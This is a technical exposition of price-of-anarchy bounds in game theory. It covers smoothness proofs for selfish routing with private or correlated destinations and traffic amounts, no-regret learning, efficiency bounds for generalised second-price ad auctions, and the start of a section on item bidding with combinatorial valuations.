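The right-hand side mixes the two routings. To separate them, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used an inequality that holds for all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$:

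$$y(z+1)\;\le\;\tfrac53\,y^2+\tfrac13\,z^2.$$

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging turns this into $5y^2+z^2-3yz-3y\ge0$. For $y=0$ the left-hand side is $z^2$, which is never negative. For $y=1$ it is $(z-1)(z-2)$, which is nonnegative for every integer $z$, although it is negative at $z=3/2$. For $y\ge2$ it is smallest at $z=3y/2$, where it equals $11y^2/4-3y$, which is positive.

Now set $y=f_e^*$ and $z=f_e$, multiply by $\alpha_e$, and add the constant part of the delay, $\beta_ef_e^*$, which is at most $\tfrac53\beta_ef_e^*$. Summing over the links gives

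$$\sum_i c_i(P_i^*,P_{-i})\;\le\;\tfrac53\,C(P^*)+\tfrac13\,C(P).$$

The left-hand side is at least $C(P)$, so $\tfrac23C(P)\le\tfrac53C(P^*)$, and the ratio is at most 5/2. The network with four drivers reaches this bound because every congested road in it has $y=1$ and $z$ equal to 1 or 2, and the inequality is an equality for these values.

Many other proofs follow the same pattern, and Roughgarden calls the games to which it applies smooth. A cost game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for an optimal outcome $a^*$ and every outcome $a$,

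$$\sum_i c_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\;\le\;\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a).$$

If $\mu<1$, the price of anarchy is then at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. In a game about welfare, the condition is

$$\sum_i u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,W(a^*)-\mu\,W(a),$$

and the bound is $(1+\mu)/\lambda$, provided that welfare is at least the sum of the players' payoffs.

A smoothness proof assumes only that each player cannot gain by switching to one fixed action. This is also true in a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the bound of 5/2 applies there. With known types, the worst case in routing is therefore the same for pure, mixed and coarse correlated equilibria. In the first-price auction, by contrast, it is 1 for mixed equilibria and 1.582 for coarse correlated ones.

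### Two sets of trips in one inequality

With private types, the proof compares the optimal routing for one type profile with the equilibrium routing for another. Let $P^*(t)$ be an optimal routing when the types are $t$. Roughgarden calls a game with private types smooth if, for all type profiles $t$ and $s$ and every outcome $a$ that is possible under $s$,

$$\sum_i c_i\big(t_i;P_i^*(t),a_{-i}\big)\;\le\;\lambda\,C\big(t;P^*(t)\big)+\mu\,C(s;a).$$

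On the left, each driver makes her trip in $t$ along her optimal path, while the other drivers make their trips in $s$. If each player has only one possible type, this is the earlier definition.

Affine routing satisfies the stronger condition with the same parameters, 5/3 and 1/3. The proof above counts how many paths of each routing use each link. It doesn't require $P_i$ and $P_i^*$ to connect the same two places, so it works unchanged when the two routings serve different trips.

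Syrgkanis independently arrived at the same condition, which he calls universal smoothness. He also showed that a weaker condition, smoothness for each type profile separately, is enough when every type can choose from the same actions and the objective is the sum of the players' payoffs. His proof for this case uses the equilibrium condition a second time, relying on the fact that no player gains by acting as if she were a different type. Drivers cannot always do this, because a path to the airport is no use to someone who has to reach the harbour, so routing with private destinations needs the stronger condition. Roughgarden knew of no interesting game that satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

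### Drawing imaginary destinations

In the proof for known types, each driver considers switching to her path in the optimal routing. If destinations are private, she cannot work out which path that is, because it depends on where everyone else is going.

Suppose there are two roads, North and South, each with a delay equal to the number of drivers on it. Ann can use either road. Ben's destination forces him to take one of them, and each is equally likely. In the optimum, Ann takes the road Ben does not need, but she doesn't know which one that is. She can instead draw a destination for Ben at random from the prior and take the road that would be optimal if that were his real destination.

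In general, player $i$ knows her own type $t_i$, draws imaginary types $s_{-i}$ for all the others, computes an optimal routing for the combined profile $(t_i,s_{-i})$, and takes her own path in it. She does not have to do this in practice. The proof needs only the fact that it would not lower her expected cost in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[c_i(t_i;\sigma(t))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t,s}\big[c_i\big(t_i;\,P_i^*(t_i,s_{-i}),\,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})\big)\big].$$

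The next step exchanges the real and the imaginary players. In the example, a real Ben who needs North and an imaginary Ben who needs South are exactly as likely as the reverse. Ann's expected cost therefore stays the same if she takes the road that is optimal given the real Ben's destination but meets the imaginary Ben on the way. For any number of players with independent types, $t_{-i}$ and $s_{-i}$ are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever $t_i$ is. We can therefore swap them on the right-hand side, which becomes

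$$\mathbb{E}_{t,s}\big[c_i\big(t_i;\,P_i^*(t),\,\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i})\big)\big].$$

All the players now take their paths in the optimum for the same profile $t$. They can also share a single imaginary profile $s$, because the proof only adds up expected costs and it makes no difference to the sum whether each player draws her own. For every pair $t$ and $s$, the smoothness condition applies to the sum of the players' costs, with $\sigma(s)$ as the outcome $a$. Taking expectations gives

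$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[C(t;\sigma(t))\big]\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[C(t;P^*(t))\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[C(s;\sigma(s))\big].$$

The profiles $s$ and $t$ have the same distribution, so the last expectation is again the expected equilibrium cost. Rearranging shows that this cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the expected optimum. The same smoothness bound therefore holds for pure equilibria with known types and for Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent private types, a result called the extension theorem. It also holds when players randomise, with the expectations also taken over their random choices.

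For affine delay functions, the theorem gives an upper bound of 5/2 with private destinations. The network with four drivers gives a matching lower bound, since a prior may put probability 1 on one type profile. The price of anarchy is therefore exactly 5/2 whether destinations are known or private. It is higher for delay functions that rise more steeply, but still the same in both settings. For each class of delay functions, earlier researchers had already found the best parameters, as well as networks with known types that reach the resulting bound.

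The theorem gives no useful bound for games that lack a good smoothness bound, though Feldman, Fu and colleagues later used other methods to bound the price of anarchy in some auctions of several items.

### Private amounts of traffic

Drivers may also differ in how much traffic they send. Suppose that player $i$ sends $w_i$ units along a single path, that $w_i$ is private, and that her cost is $w_i$ times the delay on her path. If $f_e$ and $f_e^*$ now measure amounts of traffic, a player who switches to her optimal path adds up to $f_e^*$ units to link $e$ instead of 1. The proof therefore needs parameters for which

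$$y(z+y)\;\le\;\lambda y^2+\mu z^2$$

for all non-negative real numbers $y$ and $z$. This holds when $4\mu(\lambda-1)\ge1$. The smallest value of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ under this constraint comes from $\mu=(\sqrt5-1)/4$ and $\lambda=(5+\sqrt5)/4$, and it is

$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\;\approx\;2.618.$$

This figure is also exact for both known and private types. It still holds when a player's amount of traffic and her destination are both private. The two may depend on each other, as long as different players' types are independent.

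Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006) were the first to study routing with private traffic, in *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*. They proved that a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium always exists if delays are affine. For $n$ users who each choose one of $m$ identical parallel links, they bounded the ratio by $(m+n-1)/m$. A user can always pick a link at random, which gives her an expected delay of her own traffic plus $1/m$ of everyone else's. If $T$ is the expected total traffic, the users' expected delays in equilibrium therefore add up to at most $T+(n-1)T/m$. The optimum is at least $T$, because each user's delay is at least her own traffic.

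Picking a link at random requires no knowledge of the other users, so this bound holds even if their amounts of traffic are correlated. But it grows with $n$, because Gairing and colleagues add up the users' delays without weighting them by traffic. Suppose one heavy user sends one unit, 99 users send almost nothing, and everyone picks one of two links by tossing a coin. About half of the light users then share the heavy user's link, and the delays add up to 50.5 on average, compared with about 1 if the heavy user had a link to herself. With weighted delays, the light users would hardly count. The amounts of traffic are known in this example, so here too private information does not cause the high ratio.

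### When destinations are correlated

Roughgarden constructed a routing game in which the ratio has no upper limit because the drivers' types are correlated. The game has, for example, 100 drivers and 110 links, and the delay on each link equals the number of drivers on it. Ten links chosen at random are open to everyone, and the other 100 are randomly assigned as private links, one to each driver. A driver learns which 11 links she can use, but not which of them is private. Roads without delay connect her origin and destination to exactly those 11 links, so her origin and destination encode the set. The types are correlated because any two drivers share ten links.

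If all the drivers used their private links, each would have a delay of 1 and the total would be 100, the lowest possible. But all 11 links look alike to a driver, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to pick one of her 11 at random. With probability 1/11, a driver hits on her private link and has a delay of 1. Otherwise she is on a public link, which each of the 99 others picks with probability 1/11, so her expected delay is $1+99/11=10$. The expected total is

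$$100\left(\frac1{11}\cdot1+\frac{10}{11}\cdot10\right)=\frac{10100}{11}\approx918,$$

and the ratio is 9.18. In general, with $n$ drivers and $\sqrt n$ public links, it is $\sqrt n-1+2/(\sqrt n+1)$, which grows without limit.

If the drivers knew one another's types, every equilibrium of this game would be optimal. Each driver could identify her private link and be sure of a delay of 1, whatever the others did.

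The extension theorem fails here even though the game is smooth with parameters 5/3 and 1/3. Ann can still draw imaginary types for the others, if she conditions on her own 11 links, and exchange the real drivers for the imaginary ones. But she then meets traffic that fits her 11 links, while Ben meets traffic that fits his. The smoothness condition requires all players to face the same outcome $a$, and no single imaginary profile can serve as that outcome for all 100 drivers. This problem does not arise with independent types, because a player's own type does not affect her beliefs about the others' types.

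In this example, the hypothetical deviation doesn't help Ann, because it is the same as what she already does in equilibrium. When she draws imaginary types that fit her own, each of her 11 links is equally likely to be the private one. Taking the link that is private in the imagined profile therefore means picking one of the 11 at random.

The proof would still hold for correlated types if each player's part of the optimum depended only on her own type, because she would not have to imagine the others' types. Some bounds for advertising auctions hold under correlation for this reason. In routing, however, a player's path in the optimum usually depends on where the others are going.

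### Selfishness or missing information

The drivers' selfishness causes little of the loss in this example. Imagine a planner who writes a rule for each driver in advance, telling her which link to take for each set of 11. Whichever link the rule names, it is private with probability 1/11. On average, $1000/11\approx91$ drivers therefore end up on the ten public links. Even if they always spread out evenly, the expected total cost is at least

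$$\frac{100}{11}+\frac1{10}\left(\frac{1000}{11}\right)^2\approx836.$$

The equilibrium has a cost of 918, at most 10 percent more than the planner's best result. Dispersed information accounts for a factor of at least 8.3 in the ratio of 9.18. Fujii calls this loss the strategy representability gap.

*Network congestion games are robust to variable demand* (Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder, 2019) gives a bound that seems to contradict Roughgarden's example. It studies traffic made up of large groups of tiny users. Each group has a fixed origin and destination, but chance decides which groups travel on a given day, and the groups' travel days may be correlated in any way. Users know only that their own group is travelling. With affine delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, the same bound as when demand is certain.

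Their optimum, however, is the best fixed flow. It prescribes how each group divides among its paths whenever it travels, and this division cannot depend on which other groups are on the road. Let $f$ be the equilibrium flow and $f^*$ the best fixed flow, and let $f_e$ and $f_e^*$ be the random amounts of traffic that they put on link $e$. A user can switch to a path in $f^*$ without knowing who else is travelling, so

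$$C(f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_e\ell_e(f_e)\,f_e^*\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac14\,C(f)+C(f^*),$$

which gives the ratio of 4/3. The second step uses the fact that $(\ell(x)-\ell(y))\,y\le\tfrac14\,\ell(x)\,x$ for every affine delay function. The proof needs no imaginary types and no exchange, so correlation cannot break it.

Correa and colleagues also show that the ratio has no upper bound if the optimum can adapt to who is travelling. Suppose two roads connect a suburb with a city. The narrow road has a delay equal to the traffic on it, and the wide road always has a delay of 1. There are 100 groups, each with 0.1 units of traffic. On 999 days out of 1,000, a single group chosen at random travels, and on the remaining day all of them do.

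A travelling group assigns a probability of only 9 percent to a crowded day. In equilibrium, 99.9 percent of each group takes the narrow road, which works well on an ordinary day but very badly on a crowded one, when there are ten units of traffic. The expected cost is 0.110, compared with 0.082 for the best fixed flow, which sends about half of each group down the narrow road. The ratio by this measure is 1.33. A planner who could see how many groups were travelling would send everyone down the narrow road on ordinary days, but only half a unit out of ten on crowded days. This would cost 0.020, giving a ratio of 5.6. With $m^2$ groups of size $1/m$ and a crowded day once in $m^3$ days, this ratio is roughly $m/2$.

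The apparent contradiction therefore comes from the choice of optimum, not the size of the users. Even tiny users can do arbitrarily badly compared with an optimum that adapts. Correa and colleagues extend their result to smooth games with a random set of ordinary players, so the 5/2 bound for single drivers still holds when their travel days are correlated, provided the optimum uses fixed routes. The same argument covers private destinations. Each driver can follow the planner's rule for her own type, so the smoothness condition for known types applies to every type profile. However strongly the drivers' destinations are correlated, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 5/2 times what the best rules written in advance would achieve.

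The choice of optimum matters even when the players travel independently. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who each travel with a known probability of at most $q$. It calculates the exact worst case with affine delays for an "ordinary" planner, who must fix the routes in advance, and for a "prophet" planner, who first sees who is travelling.

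| Highest travel probability $q$ | Ratio with fixed routes | Ratio with adapted routes |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| 1/2 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

If every driver's probability of travelling can be 1, the two planners can do equally well in the worst case, and the ratio is 5/2. At lower probabilities, both worst-case ratios are smaller. The 5/2 bound for independent private types is therefore exact only because the allowed priors include ones with no uncertainty, and it overstates the worst case when every driver is likely to stay at home. However, Cominetti and colleagues give an example of a single game whose ratio falls as drivers become more likely to travel, so more uncertainty does not always help.

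### Learning when destinations change daily

Computing a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can be very hard, so drivers may never reach one. With known types, a smoothness bound also covers players who use no-regret learning in repeated play. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends this result to types that change from round to round.

Each driver gets a new random destination every day, independent of the other drivers' destinations and of all earlier draws. A driver has no regret if, for each of her possible destinations, no fixed path would have been noticeably better on average than the paths she took on the days she had to go there. To analyse this process, Hartline and colleagues replace each driver with a population that has one member for each destination. Each day, one member of every population is selected at random to travel, and each member learns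 only from her own trips. The new game has many more players, but their destinations are no longer private.

Hartline and colleagues proved that play then converges, with probability 1, to the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the joint distribution generates strategies instead of actions, and the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium holds for each type of each player. The drivers' strategies may be correlated because the drivers have learned from the same history, but they are not correlated with the day's destinations, which are drawn at random each day. The proof with imaginary types therefore applies to each combination of strategies separately and gives the same bound as before. Their examples include congestion games with linear delays, again with a ratio of 5/2.

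The drivers do not need to know the prior. Imaginary destinations appear only in the proof, and a driver can learn without them as long as she observes her own costs. But convergence may be slow. Hartline and colleagues can guarantee a nearly optimal bound only after a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible strategy profiles. Ten drivers, each with two possible destinations and two paths to each destination, have $4^{10}$ strategy profiles, more than a million. This is an upper limit on the time required, and learning could be much faster in practice.

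A coarse correlated equilibrium also assumes that players follow their recommended actions even if they would prefer to do something else after seeing them. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, considers this unnatural and proposes a stricter form of learning, in which players also have no regret about failing to replace one action with another or to act as if they had a different type. Their play converges to a communication equilibrium, in which a mediator asks the players for their types and then recommends actions, and nobody gains by lying or disobeying.

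Fujii showed that most smoothness bounds for independent types carry over to the equilibria that this learning process reaches. The bounds extend in the same way to a communication equilibrium only if the mediator could have produced her recommendations by choosing a complete strategy for each player before hearing anyone's type. If her advice to Ann could depend on Ben's actual destination, Ann's path could reveal information about Ben, and the proof could no longer replace the real Ben with an imaginary one.

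## Advertising slots sold by generalised second-price auction

The 5/2 bound for routing can fail when destinations are correlated, because a driver's deviation depends on where she imagines the others are going. In the generalised second-price auction, which search engines use to sell advertising slots, a bidder can choose a useful deviation from her own value alone. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) uses this to prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2.927 under every prior, including correlated ones. For pure equilibria with known values, it places the price of anarchy between 1.259 and 1.282. Private values may add little inefficiency, because 2.927 is only an upper bound and the worst known example has a ratio of 1.259.

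### Slots, clicks and prices

A search page has several advertising slots, and an ad in slot $k$ receives $\alpha_k$ clicks, with $\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots$ Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets slot 1, the second-highest gets slot 2, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below her. If a click is worth $v$ to her and she gets slot $k$ at a price of $p$ per click, her payoff is $\alpha_k(v-p)$. Welfare is the total value of the clicks to the advertisers, which is highest when they are ranked by value per click.

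With a single slot, the generalised second-price auction is the ordinary second-price auction, in which bidding one's value is always a best response. With several slots, bidding one's value may not be a best response, because a lower slot can be cheap enough to make up for the lost clicks.

Suppose the upper slot gets one click and the lower slot half a click. A click is worth 1 to Ann and 1/2 to Ben, and both know this. Ben bids 1/2 and Ann bids 0, so Ben gets the upper slot for free and cannot do better. Ann gets half a click for free, which is worth 1/2 to her. If she outbid Ben, she would get a full click at a price of 1/2 and still earn 1/2, so she has no reason to switch. Welfare in this equilibrium is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ann had the upper slot and Ben the lower, welfare would be 1 + 1/4, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.25.

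No auction with two bidders and two slots has a worse pure equilibrium. Let the lower slot have $x$ times as many clicks as the upper one, and let Ben's value be $y$ times Ann's. Ann earns at most $x$ in the lower slot, in units of her value for the upper slot. By outbidding Ben she would earn at least $1-y$, provided that he bids no more than his value. At equilibrium, therefore, $x+y\ge1$. The ratio is

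$$\frac{1+xy}{x+y}\;\le\;\frac{1+s^2/4}{s},\qquad s=x+y,$$

because the product $xy$ is largest when $x$ and $y$ are equal. The right-hand side falls as $s$ rises from 1 to 2, so it is at most 5/4.

Caragiannis and colleagues found that the worst case for three bidders and three slots is 1.259, and that it never exceeds 1.282 for any number of slots. A weaker bound of 2 has a short proof. Number the bidders by value, so that bidder $k$ belongs in slot $k$. Let $c_k$ be the number of clicks she actually gets, and let $w_k$ be the value per click of the bidder who actually holds slot $k$. If bidder $k$ is in a lower slot, she could take slot $k$ at a price of at most $w_k$, so at equilibrium

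$$c_kv_k\;\ge\;\alpha_k(v_k-w_k).$$

This also holds if she is already in slot $k$ or higher. Both $\sum_k c_kv_k$ and $\sum_k\alpha_kw_k$ equal welfare, so adding the inequalities shows that twice the welfare is at least the optimum. To deviate this way, a bidder must know which slot she belongs in and how much its holder has bid, and with private values she knows neither.

### Why nobody may bid above her value

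These bounds all rely on the assumption that no bidder bids more than her value. Without it, the ratio has no upper limit, even with one slot and known values. Suppose the slot is worth 1 to Ann and 0.01 to Ben, but Ben bids 2 and Ann bids 0. Ben wins for free, and Ann would have to pay 2 to take the slot from him. This is an equilibrium with a ratio of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as Ben's value approaches 0.

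Ben gains nothing by bidding so much. If the next bid below his is at most 0.01, a bid of 0.01 wins him the same slot at the same price. If that bid is higher, he makes a loss. Bidding above one's value is therefore never better than bidding one's value and is sometimes worse, so Caragiannis and colleagues exclude it.

The bounds also assume that bidders maximise profit, but many advertisers now use automated bidders that maximise the value they buy instead. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) shows that the price of anarchy has no upper limit for these bidders.

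### Bidding half one's value for an unknown slot

In the auction of a single item, bidding half one's value gave a bound of 2 for first-price payments. The same deviation gives a bound of 4 here. Take any values and any bids that do not exceed them. Suppose bidder $i$ belongs in slot $k$, whose current holder has value $w_k$. If bidder $i$ bids half her value instead, then

$$u_i\!\left(\tfrac{v_i}{2},b_{-i}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\alpha_kv_i-\alpha_kw_k.$$

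To see this, suppose first that her new bid wins slot $k$ or a higher one. She gets at least $\alpha_k$ clicks at a price of at most $v_i/2$ per click, so she earns at least $\alpha_kv_i/2$. If she lands below slot $k$, at least $k$ other bidders have bid $v_i/2$ or more, so the current holder of slot $k$ must have done so too. His value is no lower than his bid, so the right-hand side is at most zero, while her payoff is never negative.

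Summing over the bidders gives

$$\sum_i u_i\!\left(\tfrac{v_i}{2},b_{-i}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}(v)-W(v;b).$$

This is a smoothness inequality with $\lambda=1/2$ and $\mu=1$, so the price of anarchy is at most $(1+1)/(1/2)=4$. The bidder doesn't need to know which slot she belongs in, because the same bid works for every slot.

### Own-type deviations and correlated priors

Caragiannis and colleagues call a game semi-smooth if each player $i$ has a deviation $a_i'(t_i)$, possibly random, that depends only on her own type and satisfies

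$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;a_i'(t_i),a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}(t)-\mu\,W(t;a)$$

for all types $t$ and all actions $a$ that players of these types might take. The expectation here runs only over the randomness in the deviation. If welfare is at least the sum of the players' payoffs, the Bayesian price of anarchy is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$ for every prior, including correlated ones.

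The proof starts from a Bayes-Nash equilibrium $\sigma$. Given her type, no player gains by deviating, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;\sigma(t))\,\big|\,t_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;a_i'(t_i),\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}))\,\big|\,t_i\big].$$

Both sides use the player's actual beliefs about the others, given her own type. Averaging over her types turns both sides into expectations over the prior, whether or not types are correlated. We can then add up the players' inequalities and apply semi-smoothness to each draw of types $t$ and the equilibrium actions $\sigma(t)$ that go with it:

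$$\mathbb{E}\,W\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\sum_iu_i\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu\,\mathbb{E}\,W.$$

Rearranging gives the bound.

The extension theorem for routing requires independent types because its proof replaces the other players' real types with imaginary ones. A deviation that depends only on a player's own type involves no imaginary types, so a proof that uses one skips this step.

An earlier proof for this auction did need independent values. *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium* (Lucier and Paes Leme, 2010) used it to lower the Bayesian bound from 8 to 3.164. The proof compares each bidder's equilibrium outcome with what she could get by aiming for a particular slot. It chooses the slot that is optimal for one draw of values but takes the rivals' bids from a separate draw. This step fails when values are correlated, for the same reason as the exchange in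 routing.

The semi-smoothness theorem gives the same figure without assuming that valuations are independent. Replacing each bidder's bid of half her value with the random bid from the first-price auction raises $\lambda$ from 1/2 to $1-1/e$, and the bound becomes $2/(1-1/e)\approx3.164$.

### Uncertain ad quality

Some ads attract more clicks than others in the same slot. Search engines therefore assign each ad a quality factor $\gamma_i$, and advertiser $i$ gets $\alpha_k\gamma_i$ clicks in slot $k$. They rank ads by $\gamma_ib_i$ rather than by bid alone, and charge each advertiser the lowest bid that would have kept her slot. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, Yahoo used to ignore quality in its ranking, which can cause a loss proportional to the range of the quality factors.

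A search engine recomputes the factors for each search, using information such as the user's location and history. When they bid, advertisers know only how the factors are distributed. The factors are also likely to be correlated across advertisers. For example, if the visitor is a bot, no ad gets a real click.

The half-value proof still works if we multiply every value and every bid by the quality factor. Its inequality holds for each possible set of factors, and a bidder can bid half her value without knowing the factors, so we can average over them. The theorem also holds when some advertisers are better informed than others. A large agency's private information about its rivals becomes part of its type.

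The bounds also cover advertisers who learn from repeated auctions, even if values and quality factors change every round. The bound of 4 holds as long as no advertiser would have done better by always bidding half her value. Lucier and Paes Leme showed that even with a few irrational bidders, total welfare stays within the same factor of what the rational bidders alone could achieve, provided the irrational bidders never bid above their values.

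### Where 2.310 and 2.927 come from

The proof of the 3.164 bound leaves out most of what the advertisers pay. Let $B_k$ be the $k$th-highest bid. The holder of slot $k-1$ pays $B_k$ for each of her $\alpha_{k-1}\ge\alpha_k$ clicks, so total revenue is at least $\sum_{k\ge2}\alpha_kB_k$. Since welfare is the bidders' payoffs plus revenue, counting the revenue improves the bound, although it does not cover the term $\alpha_1B_1$ for the top slot.

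With known values, the bidder with the highest value can deal with the top slot separately. She considers bidding her full value. This cannot win her a slot above the one she belongs in, and it earns her at least $\alpha_1(v_1-B_1)$. Every other bidder draws a bid with density $\mu/(v-y)$ between 0 and $(1-e^{-1/\mu})v$. By the same calculation as in the first-price auction, bidder $k$ then earns at least

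$$\lambda\alpha_kv_k-\mu\alpha_kB_k,\qquad\lambda=\mu\left(1-e^{-1/\mu}\right).$$

Now choose $\mu$ so that $\mu=1+\lambda$. This gives $\mu\approx1.763$ and $\lambda\approx0.763$. The top bidder's payoff from her deviation is never negative, so it is also at least $\lambda$ times $\alpha_1(v_1-B_1)$. Adding up all the payoffs and the revenue gives

$$W\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\lambda\sum_k\alpha_kB_k\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\lambda W,$$

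where $W$ and the bids stand for their expected values if bidders randomise. The ratio is at most $(1+\lambda)/\lambda\approx2.310$. Like other smoothness bounds, this one holds for mixed and coarse correlated equilibria.

With private values, a bidder does not know whether hers is the highest. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use one random bid that works reasonably well in both cases. She bids a fraction $y$ of her value, drawn with a density $g$ on $[0,1]$. If the bid she has to beat is a fraction $z$ of her value, $g$ must satisfy

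$$(1-z)\int_z^1g(y)\,dy\ge\beta-\delta z,\qquad\int_z^1(1-y)\,g(y)\,dy\ge\beta-(1+\delta)z$$

for every $z$ between 0 and 1. The first condition covers the top slot, where she pays only the bid she beats. The second covers the lower slots, where she might pay almost her own bid because she could land higher than intended. Adding revenue as before gives a bound of $(1+\delta)/\beta$. Their density never puts the bid above about 80 percent of her value. It achieves $\beta\approx0.598$ and $\delta\approx0.751$, and hence the bound of 2.927.

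If values are independent and quality factors are known, we can avoid this compromise by using imaginary rivals, as in routing. Each bidder draws values for her rivals from the prior. She bids her full value if it is the highest, and otherwise uses the random bid from the proof for known values. The inequalities in that proof hold for any bids the rivals might make, so we can swap the real rivals for the imaginary ones. The bound of 2.310 therefore also applies to Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values. We need the larger bound only when values are correlated or quality is uncertain.

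### Upper bounds and true worst cases

| Equilibrium | Worst known example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, known values | 1.259 | 1.282 |
| Mixed or coarse correlated, known values | 1.259 | 2.310 |
| Bayes-Nash, independent values, known quality | 1.259 | 2.310 |
| Bayes-Nash, any prior, uncertain quality | 1.259 | 2.927 |

For the single-item first-price auction, the figures of 1 and 1.157 are both exact, so private values do make the worst case worse. For the generalised second-price auction, the figures of 2.310 and 2.927 are only upper bounds, so some or all of the difference between them may come from the proofs. Showing that private values make this auction worse than it is in pure equilibria with known values would require a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with a ratio above 1.282.

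No such example seems to be known. The example with a ratio of 1.259 also applies to private values, as does any example with known values. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) still gives 1.259 as the best lower bound for bidders who never bid above their values, even for coarse correlated equilibria.

The same paper proves that 2.310 is exact for coarse correlated equilibria if bidders may sometimes bid above their values. On average, though, a bidder's bid times her clicks must not exceed the value she receives. In the example that reaches 2.310, one bidder has a very high value per click and should get the top slot, which has many more clicks than the others. Instead, a randomly chosen ordinary bidder bids far above her value each time and takes the slot. Each ordinary bidder does this so rarely that her average stays within the limit. The example therefore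 does not settle the worst case for bidders who never bid above their values.

### Efficient equilibria can disappear

Private values provably affect the best equilibrium. In 2007, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz and, separately, Varian showed that an efficient equilibrium always exists when values are known. In the two-slot example, Ann can bid 1 and Ben 1/4. Ann then gets the upper slot and earns 3/4, more than the 1/2 she could earn in the lower one. Ben earns 1/4 in the lower slot and would have to pay 1 for the upper one. Ann pays 1/4, which is exactly what Ben loses by not having the upper slot.

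Gomes and Sweeney showed that an efficient equilibrium may not exist when bidders draw their private values independently from the same distribution. Suppose three bidders with values uniform on [0,1] compete for two slots with one click each. In an efficient equilibrium, all three would have to follow the same increasing bidding rule $s(v)$, so that the bidder with the lowest value never gets a slot.

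Consider a bidder with value $v$ who raises her bid just enough to pass a rival with almost the same value. If the third bidder has a higher value, which has probability $1-v$, she wins a slot she would otherwise have missed and earns $v-s(v)$. If the third bidder has a lower value, she already had a slot. She now pays $s(v)$ for it instead of the third bidder's lower bid. At equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance:

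$$(1-v)\big(v-s(v)\big)=\int_0^v\big(s(v)-s(y)\big)\,dy.$$

The only solution is $s(v)=1+2v-e^v$, which rises to 0.386 at $v\approx0.69$ and then falls to 0.282 at $v=1$. It falls because a bidder with a very high value is almost certain of a slot, so she bids less to avoid the more expensive one. These bids don't rank the bidders in order of value, so no efficient equilibrium exists.

The payment rule causes this failure. *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification* (2016) compares the auction with a version in which advertisers pay their own bids. When advertisers draw their values independently from the same distribution, that version has a unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is efficient.

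## Several items sold in separate simultaneous auctions

A bidder who faces several different items has to choose which to compete for, whereas an advertiser in the generalised second-price auction submits a single bid for all the slots. The best choice depends on what the other bidders want. If a seller runs a separate first-price auction for each item, every pure equilibrium is optimal when valuations are known. If bidders randomise, the price of anarchy rises to 1.582 or 2, depending on the kind of valuation. Private valuations do not raise it further if they are independent.

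### Bids on items, values for bundles

Bidders often care about how items combine, so a valuation $v$ assigns a value $v(S)$ to every bundle $S$ of items. With 20 items there are more than a million bundles, too many for a seller to ask for a bid on each. Under item bidding, all bidders simultaneously submit one bid per item, and each item goes to its highest bidder. For each item she wins, a bidder pays her own bid in the first-price version and the highest competing bid in the second-price version. Her payoff is the value of the bundle she wins minus her payments. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, point out that anyone who bids in several eBay auctions at once is in effect playing this game.

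The losses depend on how the values of items combine. Under an additive valuation, a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Under a submodular valuation, an extra item never adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. A fractionally subadditive valuation is the maximum of several additive ones, so every bundle $T$ has supporting values $a_j$, one for each item, that add up to $v(T)$ on $T$ and to at most $v(S)$ on any other bundle $S$. Under a subadditive valuation, two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. Each class contains the ones before it. Valuations with complements, such as a left and a right shoe, are outside all of these classes.

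Here is an example of each for three interchangeable items:

| Valuation | One item | Two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Submodular | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Fractionally subadditive, not submodular | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Subadditive, not fractionally subadditive | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the third item adds more than the second, so the valuation is not submodular, but the full set has supporting values of 1 per item. In the fourth row, the full set has no supporting values. Any two of them could add up to at most 1, so all three could add up to at most 3/2, which is less than the full set's value of 2.

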